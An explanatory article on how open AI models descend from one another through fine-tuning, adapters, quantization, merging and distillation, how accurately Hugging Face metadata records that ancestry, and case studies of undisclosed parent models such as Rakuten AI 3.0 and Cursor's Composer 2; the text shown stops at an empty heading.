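# Tracing lineage and accountability through chains of merged and fine-tuned models

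## How models descend from one another

Model lineage is the record of which machine-learning models were used to make another. Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most alter one that somebody else has released and publish the result, usually on a hub, a website where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026.

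A model descends from another when it is made from that model's weights. A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations multiply their inputs by. Small models have about a billion weights, and large ones have hundreds of billions. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures its errors and slightly adjusts each weight to reduce them, repeating this many thousands of times. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, and can also keep changing the weights without help from the people who trained it. The result is a derived model. Its parent is the model it came from directly (Hugging Face's metadata uses the term "base model"), each step of derivation is a hop, and the root is the earliest ancestor, which was trained from scratch.

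In a hypothetical family of five models, a company trains the root model, A, and releases it under a license that restricts certain uses. Two developers fine-tune A, one into B and the other into C, and someone else merges B and C into M. Another person then makes a copy of M at lower numerical precision, 4 bits per weight, and uploads it as Q without declaring a parent. Anyone who wants to build on Q, or who has been harmed by it, needs to know which models are its ancestors, which license terms still bind its users, whether a given behavior came from A, B, C or a later step, and who is accountable for that behavior. The answers depend largely on what each operation preserved or erased in the weights.

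### Fine-tuning and adapters

To fine-tune model A into model B, a developer copies A's weights and trains the copy on a smaller set of new examples, such as legal documents or sample conversations. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, though most change only slightly. B keeps A's architecture and usually its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Subtracting each of A's weights from the corresponding weight in B gives B's task vector, which is the total change made by fine-tuning. B's weights don't include A's name, but they are so close to A's that someone with both files can normally detect the relation.

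An adapter achieves a similar result by training far fewer weights. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Usually, each large table of weights gets a correction that is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while a correction made from tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 needs only 131,072, under 1% as many. The published file may contain none of the parent's weights, but it can't run without the parent, so its configuration normally names the model it needs. This makes adapters the easiest derived models to trace. If the developer instead adds the correction to the parent's weights and publishes the sum, the result looks like any other fine-tune and is no easier to trace.

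### Quantization

Quantization makes a smaller copy of a model by rounding its weights. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values. Rounding to 4 bits allows only 16 values, usually with a scaling factor for each small block of weights. This shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, small enough for many home computers. The person who makes the copy normally adds no training data and wants it to behave like the original.

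Each weight in Q thus approximates the corresponding weight in M. Rounding permanently discards the exact values but preserves their overall pattern. The two files have almost no bytes in common, so a simple file comparison will not show that Q came from M.

### Merging

A merge computes new weights from those of several models, usually with no training at all. The basic formula is

W = W0 + Σ λi(Wi − W0)

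where W0 stands for the weights of the shared ancestor, Wi for those of each fine-tune, and λi for a coefficient that the person merging chooses. The term in brackets is a task vector. The formula applies to every weight separately, and it works because B and C both started from A, so that a given position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in A, 0.60 in B and 0.46 in C, and both coefficients are 0.5. In M it becomes 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.53. Because the coefficients sum to 1, the ancestor cancels out and the merge is a plain weighted average. But parent weights of 0.55 and 0.51 would also have given 0.53, so an investigator can infer nothing definite about M's parents from a single weight. Any evidence has to come from patterns across very many weights.

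Slerp, TIES and DARE are popular merging methods. Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the overall size of the weights better than averaging. TIES drops the smallest changes in each task vector, picks one direction (up or down) for each weight, and combines only the changes in that direction. DARE deletes a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. Some people instead splice models, copying some whole layers from one model and the rest from another without changing them.

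*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures how far these operations move the weights of small Qwen and Llama models, using a distance expressed as an angle. The distance is 0 for copies and close to 1.57 radians, a right angle, for models trained independently.

| Operation | Distance from the parent, or from each parent |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 10 steps | 0.0046 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 steps | 0.0176 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.020 |
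| Quantization to 4 bits | 0.258 |
| Quantization to 3 bits | 0.528 |
| Equal merge of two models, linear or slerp | 0.143–0.146 |
| TIES merge | 0.183–0.225 |
| DARE, deleting 90% of the changes | 0.77–0.81 |

Real fine-tuning goes further than the very short runs in this test. The equal merge lies halfway between the base and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen model, which implies that those two are about 0.29 apart. That is only slightly more than the 0.258 for rounding to 4 bits, which involves no training. Distance in the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behavior changed. It is a much better guide to whether models are related, since even the DARE results lie only about halfway to a right angle. As Ritch notes, it does not show which of two related models came first.

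### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. No weights pass between them, so the student's weights descend from its starting point, which may be a random initialization or a third model. To make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, DeepSeek took a Qwen model from Alibaba and trained it on text generated by its own R1 model. Comparing the weights would connect the result to Qwen, but R1's influence would show only in how the model behaves.

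Ritch states that the distance cannot detect distillation alone, and one of the test pairs suggests that a long distillation can also hide real descent. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling at length, yet the measured distance between the two is 1.565, which is what one would expect for unrelated models. Hugging Face's metadata does not help much either, because it has no label for distillation. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the relations an uploader can declare as fine-tune, adapter, quantized and merge.

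### Why a model is not like a software package

People tracing models could borrow methods from software developers, who have dealt with inherited components for decades. A program normally refers to its components by name and version. For example, a web application might list a date-handling library at version 2.4.1. The installer fetches exactly that version, and the library remains separate from the rest of the program. If someone finds a flaw in the library, the developer replaces it with version 2.4.2.

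This arrangement makes possible a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and their origins. A security team can search the list for components with known flaws.

According to Chen and colleagues, a programmer imports a library as a passive part pinned to a version, whereas reusing a model usually means performing an operation on it that creates a new model, which inherits weights and behaviors from its parents. M does not call on B when it runs, because B's weights are already mixed into M's. If B's developer fixes a fault and publishes a new version, M and Q stay the same. The stranger who uploaded Q also cannot remove B by deleting a line of code. Only the separately published adapter is somewhat like software with a dependency, because it still needs its parent to run.

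Using weekly snapshots from March to July 2025, Chen and colleagues found that uploaders deleted an average of 127 parent models a week, which left 528 models further down untraceable. A full fine-tune of a deleted model keeps working, while an adapter may stop working, but in both cases an investigator loses the file needed for a comparison. They also found that about 8% of models had a substantive change to their files after release, but only 0.1% used the metadata field that points to a newer version. Even when the parent is named correctly, it may therefore be unclear which version of it the developer copied. The SBOM can be extended to models, but it can only list ancestry that somebody has already established.

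### The size and shape of the lineage graph

The models on a hub and the derivation steps between them form a network called the lineage graph. Chen and colleagues assembled one from the metadata of every public model on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. It had 1.82 million models, 540,838 of them derived from others. Fine-tunes, including adapters, made up 79% of the derived models, quantized copies 19% and merges 2%.

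A second count casts some doubt on these shares. Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, counted the same hub five days later and found almost the same numbers of quantized models (98,143) and merges (13,028). But their 115,211 fine-tunes and 79,254 adapters add up to less than half of the 427,475 that Chen and colleagues report for the two types combined. Differences in scope may explain part of the gap, since Rahman and colleagues set out to map language models, while the larger count includes all kinds of models, such as image generators.

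In the count by Chen and colleagues, 31% of models had a declared relation, as parent or derived model, and these drew 88% of downloads. Most of those downloads were of parents. Derived models, some of which are also parents, accounted for only about 15% of all downloads. This figure probably understates how much people rely on derived models, because automated software keeps downloading certain old models that hardly anyone uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, corrected for this by counting only downloads of models less than a year old. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded came from lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models in quantized form. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Uploaders like Q's are now a main channel through which models reach users.

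Organizations, not just hobbyists, derive models from existing ones. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise converted from Chinese models, according to Hugging Face figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The same figures show that 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

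A few root models have very large families. Chen and colleagues found 25,184 root models with descendants. Four in five of these families had five members or fewer, but Qwen1.5-0.5B alone had 32,497 models derived directly from it. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's count, reports that by the summer of 2026 there were 151,448 models based on Qwen, and that the number was growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day.

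A family without merges is a tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, describe one that began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and grew to 147 models over five generations. The root had eighteen direct descendants, thirteen of them quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Merges break this form because they have several parents, 65 in the most extreme case that Chen and colleagues found. They also multiply the routes by which something can pass from a root to a late descendant. A model merged from B and C has two lines back to A, and a further merge can double the number again. This is presumably why merging is the most frequent operation in 48.5% of the roughly one million chains in the graph, although merges are so small a share of the models. (Chen and colleagues give 540,838 as the number of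 relations as well as of derived models. With several parents to a merge, the true number of relations must be higher.)

The average chain length was 6, and about 6% of chains had more than 15 hops. The longest had 40, from Cohere's Command R to a model called command-r-1-layer. All 40 steps are labeled "fine-tune", but the final model's name suggests that somebody removed the layers one by one, and the hub has no label for that operation.

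The combination of a fine-tune, a merge and a quantization in Q's lineage is ordinary, and 28% of chains contain all three operations. But Q would not appear in any of these chains because its uploader declared no parent. It would instead be one of the 1.25 million models that Chen and colleagues classify as isolated. That group certainly includes other derived models whose uploaders left the parent field blank.

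## Reading the parentage a hub declares

The quickest way to look for a model's parents is to open its page on the hub and read what the uploader wrote. On Hugging Face this information comes from the model card, a text file named README.md that sits alongside the weights in the model's repository. Most of the card is free text for people. At the top is a block of metadata, a list of named fields that software can read. If M's creator had filled it in properly, it might contain these lines:

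```
license: other
license_name: license-of-model-a
base_model:
- developer-b/B
- developer-c/C
base_model_relation: merge
```

### The fields and who fills them in

Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the official documentation, covers five fields that bear on ancestry.

| Field | What the uploader enters | What the hub does with it |
|---|---|---|
| base_model | The name of one parent, or a list of several | Displays the parent and lets users search for models derived from it |
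| base_model_relation | "finetune", "adapter", "quantized" or "merge" | Infers the type if the uploader leaves it out |
| license | A standard identifier, or "other" with a name and a link | Displays the license and lets users filter by it |
| datasets | The names of the training datasets | Lists them and links to those on the hub |
| new_version | The name of a model that replaces this one | Links to the latest replacement |

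The uploader is responsible for all of these fields and can set them through a form on the website, by editing the file directly or from a program. Many software libraries also add metadata automatically during upload, so a training tool may have filled in a field without the uploader deliberately declaring anything. This isn't necessarily a problem, since the tool has a record of which model it loaded.

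Once an uploader has named a parent, the hub can infer the type of relation. Its documentation doesn't describe any attempt to identify a parent the uploader left out, compare the new weights with those of the named parent, or check that the license is compatible with the parent's and that the listed datasets were the ones used. An uploader can therefore name the wrong parent, or the right parent with the wrong relation. Snider and Virgil, for example, had labeled a fine-tune of Google's Gemma 4 as "quantized". They explain in *docs*, a note attached to an edit of one of their own model cards, that they changed the label so that the hub would place the model correctly in its family.

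The hub displays a model's family in a panel called the model tree. M's page would name B and C there, and a visitor to B's page could find M among its derived models. Laufer and colleagues describe how the hub also turns each declared relation into a machine-readable tag, such as "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name, and how researchers assemble lineage graphs from these tags. Since the spring of 2026 an investigator can also print a card's metadata block with a single command, according to the release notes *New CLI commands*.

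A recent change makes an empty field more misleading. On 28 May 2026 the hub added a "Base only" switch to its list of models. According to Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026), the switch hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization and leaves "just the original base models". It can presumably hide only the models that the hub has on record as derived, so a copy with no declared parent would stay in the list among the originals.

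### A name without a version

An uploader can't use these fields to pin a parent to an exact revision, because the base_model field, as documented, takes only the name of a repository. M's creator can name developer-b/B but would have to put the revision in the free text, where software is unlikely to find it. The hub does keep the necessary records. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists versioning and a commit history (a log of every saved change) as repository features, and the command-line tool can list a repository's files as they stood at a chosen revision.

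The documentation of the ancestry fields was the same in June and August 2026. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for May and June lists accounts for automated services, new filters and a safer way to publish, but no new relation type and no field for a parent's revision.

This can lead an investigation to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that B's developer publishes weights in March, M's creator copies them in April, and B's developer replaces them in June to remove a harmful behavior. M's card still points to B, but B's page now offers the June weights. Someone who tests those weights will not find the behavior and may conclude that it came from C or from the merge.

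Model names rarely help to tell such versions apart. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that developers did not record 40.87% of changes to weight files in either the version in the model's name or the documentation. The new_version field points from an old repository to its replacement, so it helps only when a developer publishes the new weights in a separate repository and then edits the old card.

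Chen and colleagues propose that the hub require a checksum of the parent whenever someone uploads a derived model. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. They also suggest a service that stores a fixed snapshot of a model's full ancestry, like the lock files programmers use to record the exact version of every library.

### How often the declarations are right

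The best evidence on accuracy comes from an audit by Chen and colleagues. They drew a random sample of 378 from the 24,686 models that made up the most downloaded 10% of those labeled for text generation. Two of the researchers independently checked each declared relation against developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge of the field, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.921 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance).

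| Result of the review | Models |
|---|---|
| Declared a parent, correctly | 172 |
| Declared a parent, with an error | 5 |
| Declared no parent but was derived from another model | 79 |
| Declared no parent and was not derived | 122 |

Two measures summarize this. Precision is the share of declarations that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models that have a correct declaration:

precision = 172 / (172 + 5) = 97.2%

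recall = 172 / (172 + 79) = 68.5%

The recall figure leaves out the five models with errors, which were probably also derived from other models. Including them in the denominator lowers recall to 172/256, or 67.2%. But Chen and colleagues describe at least one error in the type of relation rather than the parent's name. If all five errors are like that, 177 of 256 models have the right parent listed, or 69.1%. Both figures are about two-thirds, and with a sample of this size, the true value for much-downloaded text models could plausibly be from 63% to 74%.

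A declared parent is therefore good evidence of a model's parentage, but an empty field is very weak evidence that a model is original. Of the 201 models that declared no parent, 79 (39%) were derived from another model. Carelessness explains at least some of the omissions. Google, for example, did not link gemma-2b-it to its base model, though the name makes the connection obvious and Google had no apparent reason to hide it.

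The 97.2% precision warrants some caution, however. The reviewers relied on documents and expertise, so they might not have noticed a false claim that was consistent across a developer's website and model card. Most uploaders also have no motive to lie about a parent, so the figure is weak evidence about the few who do, such as someone who wants to escape a license.

Omissions also accumulate along a chain. If each hop had an independent 68.5% chance of a correct declaration, the fields would fully document a three-hop line, such as the one from Q through M and B to A, only 32% of the time, and a six-hop line 10% of the time. Real hops are not independent, because some communities document their models much better than others, but longer lines are still more likely to have a gap.

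The other fields were in worse condition. No license appeared for 28.3% of the sampled models, which leaves the terms for everything derived from them in doubt. Of the 371 models that should have named a training dataset, 76.8% did not, and among those marked as fine-tunes only 11 of 41 did. This matters for tracing harm, since the fine-tuning data is an obvious place to look for the source of a new behavior. In all, 96.0% of the models had at least one of five fields missing or wrong. That number sounds like a verdict on ancestry, but it mostly reflects the missing datasets and the missing performance results, which 82.8% of the models lacked. (The fifth field was the prompt template, the format in which a model expects its input.)

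### Why other counts look worse

In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) set out to map the whole hub, which then had more than 1.5 million models, and found only about 400,000 labeled relations. They write that over 60% of the map is unknown, mainly because uploaders often don't name a parent. They also give about 60% as the share of models without any documentation, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how much is missing.

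The two results do not conflict, because they are shares of different groups. The 68.5% is a share of models that the reviewers confirmed by hand to be derived. A count of the entire hub also includes root models and small experiments trained from scratch, whose uploaders are right to leave the field empty. By that count, Chen and colleagues' data look just as bad, since about 70% of all models declare no parent.

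The populations also differ. Chen and colleagues audited popular text models, which other people use and ask questions about, while the hub includes huge numbers of uploads that hardly anyone has opened. Neither study estimates recall for the entire hub. If 39% of all models with an empty field were derived, as in the sample, there would be about 500,000 undeclared descendants and recall would be around 52%. These estimates are unreliable because the share could be higher or lower among obscure uploads. Popular models can be poorly documented too. Horwitz and colleagues note that MobileNet, an image-recognition model with over 70 million downloads a month, had only five documented fine-tunes.

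The researchers disagree about the remedy. Chen and colleagues want the hub to enforce stricter metadata requirements. Horwitz and colleagues expect any attempt to force documentation on model creators to fail, as it has with computer code, and point out that new rules would do nothing for the millions of models already online. The audit lends some support to stricter rules, because missing entries are a bigger problem than wrong ones. However, people who must fill in a field to complete an upload may enter whatever gets them past it, which could lower precision. Having more tools record the parent automatically would probably be better.

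### Relations the labels cannot express

Sometimes none of the four labels fits, even when the uploader is careful. The most common case may be format conversion, in which someone rewrites a model's file so that different software can run it. Chen and colleagues give two examples. Qdrant, a search-software company, published a quantized copy of bge-small-en-v1.5 in ONNX, a format that many programs can read, but none of the labels can record the change of format. The mlx-community account converted Qwen3-0.6B for Apple's MLX software, and the hub lists the result as a fine-tune.

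The second label wrongly describes a conversion as a fine-tune. Further training may make a fine-tune behave quite differently from its parent, while a conversion should behave the same. An investigator who found a harmful behavior in the MLX copy and trusted the label would look for a training run that never took place, when the behavior almost certainly came from Qwen3-0.6B or an earlier ancestor.

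Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights or layers, has no label either. This presumably explains the 40 supposed fine-tunes that lead to command-r-1-layer. Distillation fits the scheme even less well, because the scheme has no field for the teacher model. An uploader who adds the teacher to the base_model list may make the record more misleading, because the documentation treats a list of two or more models as a merge.

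Chen and colleagues recommend adding labels for pruning, conversion and distillation. In August 2026 the documentation still listed only the original four.

### When a parent disappears

A correct declaration can stop being useful if someone deletes the model it names. Chen and colleagues counted 6,190 models that uploaders deleted in an average week. Of these, 127 were parents, with 299 direct descendants between them. Including more distant descendants raises the number of models left untraceable each week to 528, which would add up to over 27,000 in a year.

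When a root model disappears from a hub, its direct descendants still have its name in their metadata, but the link no longer works. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models, nearly 5%, were missing. The best-known was stable-diffusion-v1-5, an image generator published by Runway, whose removal left 3,038 broken references. They could restore it to their map because so many models still listed it in their metadata. An investigator in this position knows what the parent was but needs to find a copy of its weights elsewhere.

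Deleting a model in the middle of a chain does more damage, because its card also named its own parents. Suppose Q's uploader had declared M as its parent, and M's creator then deleted M. Q's card would still name M, but the record that M came from B and C would be gone, along with the declared connection to A. Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep local copies of important root models where the license permits. For tracing, it would make sense to save the cards of all the intermediate models as well, since the cards take up almost no space.

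### What the card text adds

When the base_model field is empty, the card's free text may still name the parent. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, measured how often this works using HuggingBench, a benchmark built from Hugging Face data collected in December 2024. One of its tasks is to identify the parent of a derived model. The released cards contain only text, without their original metadata blocks. Podstawski wrote a simple program that ranks every model name in a card by order of appearance.

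Across 2,055 test cases, the correct parent appeared in the card's text in 54.3%, and it was almost always the first model named (54.2% of all cases). For comparison, Podstawski ran a method that ignores the text and predicts missing links from the pattern of known ones, which ranked the correct parent first in 44.2% of cases.

The two methods work better together than alone. A standard score for rankings gives 1 point if the right answer is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, then averages the points. The text alone scored 0.542 and the link patterns alone 0.549, but a combined ranking that put models named in the card first scored 0.831. That is an impressive improvement for a search tool, but a parent predicted from link patterns is only a lead as evidence of origin, because the prediction is based on what other models descend from and not on anything done to this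 one.

The results probably overstate how much the text can recover when the field is empty. The test cases are relations already recorded on the hub, so most of the uploaders, or their tools, had declared the parent in the metadata. The same tools often write the text. Laufer and colleagues found phrases such as "automatically generated" in the cards of about 30% of derived models, and an uploader who bypasses such a tool may omit both the field and the sentence. They also found that missing cards are far more common among models with no declared relatives, which are the ones an investigator needs help with. And 94% of the test cases were fine-tunes, so the audit provides little evidence about quantized copies like Q.

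*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier analysis, covered cards in general. Of the more than 800,000 models it reports on, at least 36% had no card. The researchers used a language model to read the remaining cards, and it found nothing useful about ancestry in roughly 35% of them. That left about 330,000 informative cards, but many named only the root and skipped the models in between. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. So at most 165,000 models, or one in five, had a card that named their parent, although the total again includes models with no parent to name.

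The difference between root and parent matters for accountability because a card that credits A for a model made from M leaves out everyone who changed the weights in between. Any of them might have introduced the behavior in question.

Repository names offer a few more hints, but Ajibode and colleagues found that only 17% of derived language models had names that indicated how they were made. Sometimes the hub has no information about a model's parentage. Longpre and colleagues trained annotators with a background in computer science to determine whether models were derived from others, and told them to consult accompanying papers and code repositories where necessary. This work is slow and depends on someone having documented the facts.

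### What the fields show for Q

Q's page lists no parent. The hub infers how two models are related only after the uploader of one has named the other, so it cannot infer that Q is a quantized copy of M. Q would probably still appear with "Base only" switched on, as if the stranger had trained it from scratch. If the stranger chose a permissive license from the menu, the page would display that license, despite the restrictions that came with A.

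The free text might help if the stranger copied M's card along with its weights. Horwitz and colleagues note that many people merge models with a few popular tools, which typically write the parents' names into the card. So a copied card could name B and C without mentioning M, and a reader might take Q for a separate merge of the same two models.

Tracing Q's ancestry is much easier if an investigator finds some other way to connect Q to M. M's card probably lists B and C, their cards may well list A, and such declarations are usually correct. Starting from A is harder because the declared relations lead through B and C to M, but M's page doesn't mention Q.

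## Checking a claimed origin from files and identifiers

An uploader can write anything in a model card, but some of the other files in a repository have to be accurate for the model to run. These files specify how many layers the model has, how large they are and how to split text into tokens. Anyone can compare them with a suspected parent's files in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. If a company offers a model only as an online service, investigators have to look for clues in the service's responses and in what the company has published.

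| Check | What a match supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture name and layer sizes | The models have the same design | Someone trained a new model to that design, or both models have a common ancestor |
| Number of weights | The models probably have the same design | Rounded figures, or a borrowed design |
| Tokenizer | One developer reused the other's tokenizer | The developer paired it with newly trained weights |
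| Leftover copyright notice | Somebody copied the file that contains it | The file holds code, and the weights are new |
| Model name in a service's responses | The operator uses that name internally | An outdated or misleading label |

### Configuration files and sizes

A language model's settings are usually in a short text file called config.json. DeepSeek-R1's file, hosted on Hugging Face, lists the architecture name "deepseek_v3", a hidden size of 7,168 (how many numbers represent each piece of text inside the model) and 61 layers. It also lists 256 "experts", blocks of weights within a layer, of which the model uses 8 for each piece of text. Developers of such mixture-of-experts models generally quote two sizes, the total number of weights (or parameters) and the smaller number active at once.

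The total follows almost entirely from the settings. In this design an expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 weights. There are 257 experts in a layer, counting one that is always active, and 58 of the layers have experts:

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 × 257 × 58 ≈ 656 billion

That accounts for nearly all of the 671 billion weights in DeepSeek V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1. So once an investigator knows the settings match, a matching total number of weights adds very little evidence.

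A match on a dozen settings is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it shows only that one developer used the other's design, and the weights may still be new. The documentation of EasyDeL, a software library, shows how to create a DeepSeek-V3-style configuration, from which a programmer can build a model with random weights and train it. Companies do borrow designs openly. Thinking Machines, a US company, released a model called Inkling in July 2026 and credited its mixture-of-experts design to DeepSeek-V3, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion weights, too many for it to be a simple copy of V3.

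The same article treats the Indian company Sarvam AI as another user of DeepSeek's model, because Sarvam used an attention design and a training method that DeepSeek introduced. This is weak evidence, since anyone can implement a published method. Sarvam's chief executive said the team admired DeepSeek and learned from it, which is compatible with the company's statement that it trained its model from scratch.

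Configuration files also can't distinguish close relatives. R1 and V3 have the same architecture name, hidden size and number of layers. In the hypothetical family, A, B, C and M would have the same settings, so Q's configuration could connect it to the family but not to M in particular.

A mismatch is not conclusive either. An uploader can change the architecture name, although standard software may then fail to load the model without extra code. The layer sizes are harder to disguise because they have to fit the tables of weights, but the layer count will change if someone removes layers. Quantization can also distort the displayed number of weights. The hub lists rakuten-junliu's *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a 4-bit copy of a model with 671 billion weights, at 380 billion, presumably because the file packs two weights into each byte and the hub counts the bytes. An investigator who relied on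 the displayed size could wrongly rule out the true parent of a copy like Q.

### Tokenizers and leftover notices

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a numbered list of tens of thousands of text fragments or more. Two developers working independently are very unlikely to produce the same list in the same order, so identical vocabularies mean that one developer reused the other's or that both took it from a third party. But a developer can download a tokenizer and train new weights for it, so a matching vocabulary doesn't show that the weights were also reused.

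Developers can also change the tokenizer of an existing model. NVIDIA's *rakuten / rakutenai-7b-instruct* describes an earlier model from Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce group. Rakuten openly named Mistral-7B as the model's parent and extended Mistral's vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 48,000 to process Japanese more efficiently. Checking only whether the two tokenizers were identical would have missed this relation, but counting their shared entries would have revealed it.

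Sometimes a developer copies a file and leaves the original copyright notice in it. 虎嗅网 reports that Upstage, a finalist in South Korea's national model competition, copied components from the Chinese developer Zhipu's GLM and did not remove all of Zhipu's notices. A notice like this is good evidence of where the file came from. But such notices usually cover code, and a company can run copied code with weights it trained itself.

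### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

Rakuten developed its third-generation model with support from GENIAC, a Japanese government program for domestic AI. When Rakuten (2025) unveiled the model on 18 December, it credited "the best models from the open source community". On 17 March, Rakuten (2026) released the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 license and called the model Japan's largest high-performance AI model. In the March announcement, Rakuten shortened the phrase to "the best from the open source community", gave the size as approximately 700 billion parameters, and did not mention DeepSeek.

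Within hours, outsiders identified DeepSeek-V3 as the likely parent. Coinlive reported the same day that users had found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file. According to KOCPC, the hidden size of 7,168 and the 61 layers also matched V3. The model card from Rakuten (2026) gives more exact parameter counts than the announcement, 671 billion in total and 37 billion active, and both match V3's.

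None of this proves that Rakuten copied the weights, since it could have trained a new model to DeepSeek's design. That would have been a strange and very expensive choice when DeepSeek's weights were free to download. Rakuten's references to open-source models and fine-tuning also suggest copying. Because both sets of weights are public, a statistical comparison could settle the question.

A separate complaint concerned the license. 虎嗅网 reports that Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's MIT license file with its own Apache 2.0 license, and added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright only after users objected. The MIT license lets people modify a work, sell it and add their own terms, provided that copies include the original copyright notice and the license text. If Rakuten used DeepSeek's MIT-licensed material, it breached the license by omitting the notice, at least until it corrected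 the omission. Its announcement was uninformative but did not breach the license, which does not require anyone to name the parent model in a press release.

Rakuten's obligations also depended on which version of V3 it had used. DeepSeek released the original weights in December 2024 under a license that requires anyone who distributes a derived model to impose the same restrictions on use (ScanCode LicenseDB, *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*). It adopted the MIT license for V3's weights with an update in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025). Apache 2.0 has no such restrictions on use, so if Rakuten had started from the original version, adding a copyright notice would not have been enough.

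The configuration file cannot show whether Rakuten used the original V3 or the March 2025 version, because both have the same architecture. TylorShine, an outside developer, assumed it was the later version. *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* describes a merge that subtracts the March 2025 weights from Rakuten's and adds the difference to a version of R1. The merge does not confirm the assumption, because the original V3's weight tables are the same size and the subtraction would have worked with them too.

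Rakuten's direct response seems to have been limited to the NOTICE file. In July 2026 the text of its model card still didn't name DeepSeek, and Rakuten's AI website refers to "building these models internally". In a submission to a government council on 22 May, *AI の導入・活用の徹底的な強化に向けた意見*, the company's founder argued that Japan would fall behind if it insisted on making everything domestically (三木谷, 2026). He wanted state support for domestic AI to keep covering models built on global open-source ones, provided they raised no security concerns. This is a reasonable case for using foreign models, but not for leaving them unnamed.

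### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a US company that makes an AI code editor, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Users could reach the model only through Cursor's service, so they had no configuration file to open. But a developer examining the service's responses found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", 虎嗅网 reports. "kimi-k2p5" evidently refers to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, and "0317" looks like a date.

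This label was more specific than anything in Rakuten's configuration file, because it named a particular parent and suggested what Cursor had done to it, but Cursor could have chosen it for any reason. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* also reports that Moonshot's staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. Outsiders can sometimes test a hosted tokenizer by sending unusual strings and comparing the number of tokens the service reports for each.

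Yulun Du of Moonshot then publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why the company wasn't respecting the license. Moonshot had released K2.5 under a modified MIT license that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the user interface. WhyOps estimated Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, over eight times the threshold, and found that Cursor didn't display the name as required.

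Cursor confirmed the parent model after users pressed it for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, emphasized how much of the training was Cursor's own. He also said the company complied with the license through its arrangements with partners such as Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. Moonshot's Kimi account supported this, saying, in Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary, that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted training and inference platform under an authorized commercial partnership. The account also congratulated Cursor on the launch. WhyOps writes that this came within 24 hours, after two other Moonshot employees had deleted posts supporting the accusation.

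Cursor plainly failed to disclose the parent model at launch, but it is much harder to establish that this breached the license. The owner of a model can offer it to the public on one set of terms and to a business partner on another. If the public license governed Cursor's use, the nondisclosure was a breach, because that license required attribution. If the partnership came with different terms, the attribution clause may not have applied. Those terms are private, and the company entitled to complain has said the use was authorized. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling the nondisclosure a breach, even though Cursor appears to have been far above the public license's revenue threshold.

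The episode also shows that a public license can reveal little about who has permission to do what. WhyOps attributes Du's accusation to ignorance of the partnership. If that is right, even a senior employee of the parent model's developer could not tell a licensed derivative from an unlicensed one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as another derivative of K2.5, so the dispute did not end Cursor's use of K2.5.

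### HUMAIN M3 and MiniMax M3

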